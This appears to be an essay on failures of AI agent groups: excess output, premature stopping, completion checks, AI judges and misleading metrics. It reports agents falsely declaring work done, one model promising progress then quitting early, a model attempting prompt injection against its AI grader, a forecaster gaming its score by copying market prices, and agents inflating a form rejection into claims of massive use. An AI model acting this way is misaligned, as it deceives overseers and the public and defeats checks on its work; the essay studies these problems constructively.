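Agents encouraged to be creative wrote nearly twice as many artifacts as those with minimal guidance, and their populations died out about fifteen times sooner. Claude models labelled the agents' logs and found 4.22 instances of artifact creation per agent, 0.25 of foraging and 0.018 of reproduction.

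The low reproduction rate accounts for much of the collapse. No agent can live longer than 100 steps, so a population that survives 108 steps on average has barely produced a second generation. Reproducing uses energy, so the agents may have failed to reproduce because they neglected to eat.

The extra artifacts were not more original either. Claude rated each one against everything agents in the same run had already written. It put 0.19% of the creative agents' artifacts in the top band for novelty, compared with 0.21% of those from agents given minimal guidance. The creative agents' artifacts scored slightly higher on a measure of complexity (0.73 compared with 0.68).

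These results count against the idea that agents produce documents because nothing marks the end of their work. All three groups were in open-ended situations, yet the group whose prompt contained only the rules of the world wrote the fewest artifacts. Its populations lasted almost as long as those with minimal guidance. At least for this model, an open-ended situation was not enough to make agents write many documents, though they did write many when asked to be creative.

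Village goals may work similarly. An instruction to brainstorm, create something or raise as much as possible can sound like a request for more output, and agents can always comply by writing. If so, staff could test different wording before building a new way to detect completion.

### Stopping too soon

Agents also stop before the work is finished. Kozobarich describes Village agents declaring a task complete without checking whether the result was any good. When one announced it was stopping for the day, others did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose short sessions kept breaking, repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early.

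A missing completion signal can explain both why agents stop too early and why they prepare endlessly, because an agent that can't tell whether it has finished may guess wrong in either direction. A habit of talking could not easily explain why agents fall silent. But an explanation that fits both errors is hard to refute unless it predicts which one will happen. The agents that stopped here also had more specific reasons to do so, since Sonnet 4.5 had broken tools and the others were imitating a colleague.

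Staff eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents. Kozobarich reports that only repeated nudges got Sonnet 4.5 back to work. She gives no figures for what it then achieved.

Inactivity triggers this kind of nudge, so an agent can satisfy it by doing anything. GPT-5.4's repeated searches of the Village's history would have counted as activity. An automatic prompt stopped DeepSeek-V3.2's monitoring updates only briefly. A reminder that named the next unfinished task would be harder to satisfy with another update, but someone would have to keep a correct list of tasks.

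Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own explanation for why agents find it hard to stop: "My architecture rewards activity." This is weak evidence, because a model can't observe how its developer trained it. It has also read plenty of human writing about agents that never stop, so it could have written this sentence even if it were false. The explanation is partly correct, since the Village's scaffold keeps giving an agent turns until the session ends, but those turns only let the agent act and don't reward it for acting.

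### Tests written beforehand and outside judges

The most direct remedy is to define success before the work begins and to check for it with something other than the agents' own judgment. Software can run a test as often as necessary with little computation. Each verification stage also has to contain actual tests, since McEntire's pipeline had nine stages that each passed zero out of zero.

None of the cases above compares the same group with and without a test agreed in advance. Wildfeuer came closest when he added a check to Rappterbook, but he changed the task and the instructions at the same time, and the check detected whether code existed, not whether it worked.

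Some goals, such as writing a good guide for volunteers, are hard to test automatically. A separate model can judge the result instead, and Kozobarich notes that AI companies have begun building this kind of grading into their scaffolds. Judges have had mixed results so far. Cursor dropped the judge that decided when its coding agents should continue, and Anthropic found that a manager running on the same model as its shopkeeper had many of the same blind spots.

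A capable agent may also try to influence the judge. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* reports that during Anthropic's testing, Claude Mythos Preview attempted a prompt injection against another AI that was grading its work on a coding task. The model wrote text intended to make the grader follow its instructions. One attempt is little evidence of how often this happens, but it is a reason to give the judge evidence that the agent did not write, such as the output of a test run by separate software.

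### Choosing rules by their results

Researchers have measured the effect of judging by results in one area related to Hall's experiment, the rules agents follow. *Internal vs. External*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compares rules that agents agree on through discussion with rules that an outside process selects. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* describes such a process for a simulated society of six agents. Software proposes a change to the rules, tests it in simulation, keeps it if it works, and repeats.

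Across 180 runs, the selected rules did significantly better than the deliberated ones in situations where the agents gained by acting together (*p* < 0.01). Neither method improved results in a market where agents traded in pairs. The comparison supports checking rules against results, though some of the advantage presumably comes from trying many rulebooks and discarding the failures, which a group that deliberates once cannot do.

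The selected rules failed badly when the situation changed. One test was a public goods game, in which each agent pays into a common pool, the game multiplies the pool by *m*, and the agents share the result equally. If all the agents pay in the same amount, each gets back *m* times what it paid. At *m* = 2 they double their money, so a rule that everyone must contribute works well. At *m* = 0.75, an agent that pays in 10 gets back 7.5. The selected rulebook still forced the agents to contribute, so they lost money, and the rulebook did worse than every other method.

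A completion check can go out of date in the same way. Requiring a second reviewer for every change may help while a project has many errors but waste turns later. Whoever sets the check has to reconsider it when the work changes.

### How a poor measure creates new paperwork

Agents can also score well on a measure without achieving its purpose. Free Systems built an agent to forecast more than 30 contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Every night, the agent reviewed its scores and rewrote its forecasting code. It became more accurate by learning to copy the market price, because it had been wrong every time it disagreed with the market. Its forecasts were then as good as the market's but added no new information.

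Here the agent had prompt, objective feedback from the outside world, but the researchers measured the wrong thing. If they had scored the agent on how much smaller its error was than the market's, copying the market price would have earned zero. The agent would not have had better information, but the researchers would have seen from the score that it was adding nothing.

In a group, a poor measure of success can create work for everyone. During the Village's project to reduce poverty, the agents offered their benefits checker to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents treated it as "social proof" that their tool was useful, and Kozobarich reports that they saved a note in memory to mention it in all future outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential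 beneficiaries.

The agents could not easily find out whether the tool had helped a poor family, so they collected statements that it was useful instead, and each new email repeated and enlarged the claim. Counting emails or endorsements would have made this look like progress. A count of households that had used the tool to claim a benefit would have been much harder to inflate, if it came from the households or the agency paying them rather than from the agents.
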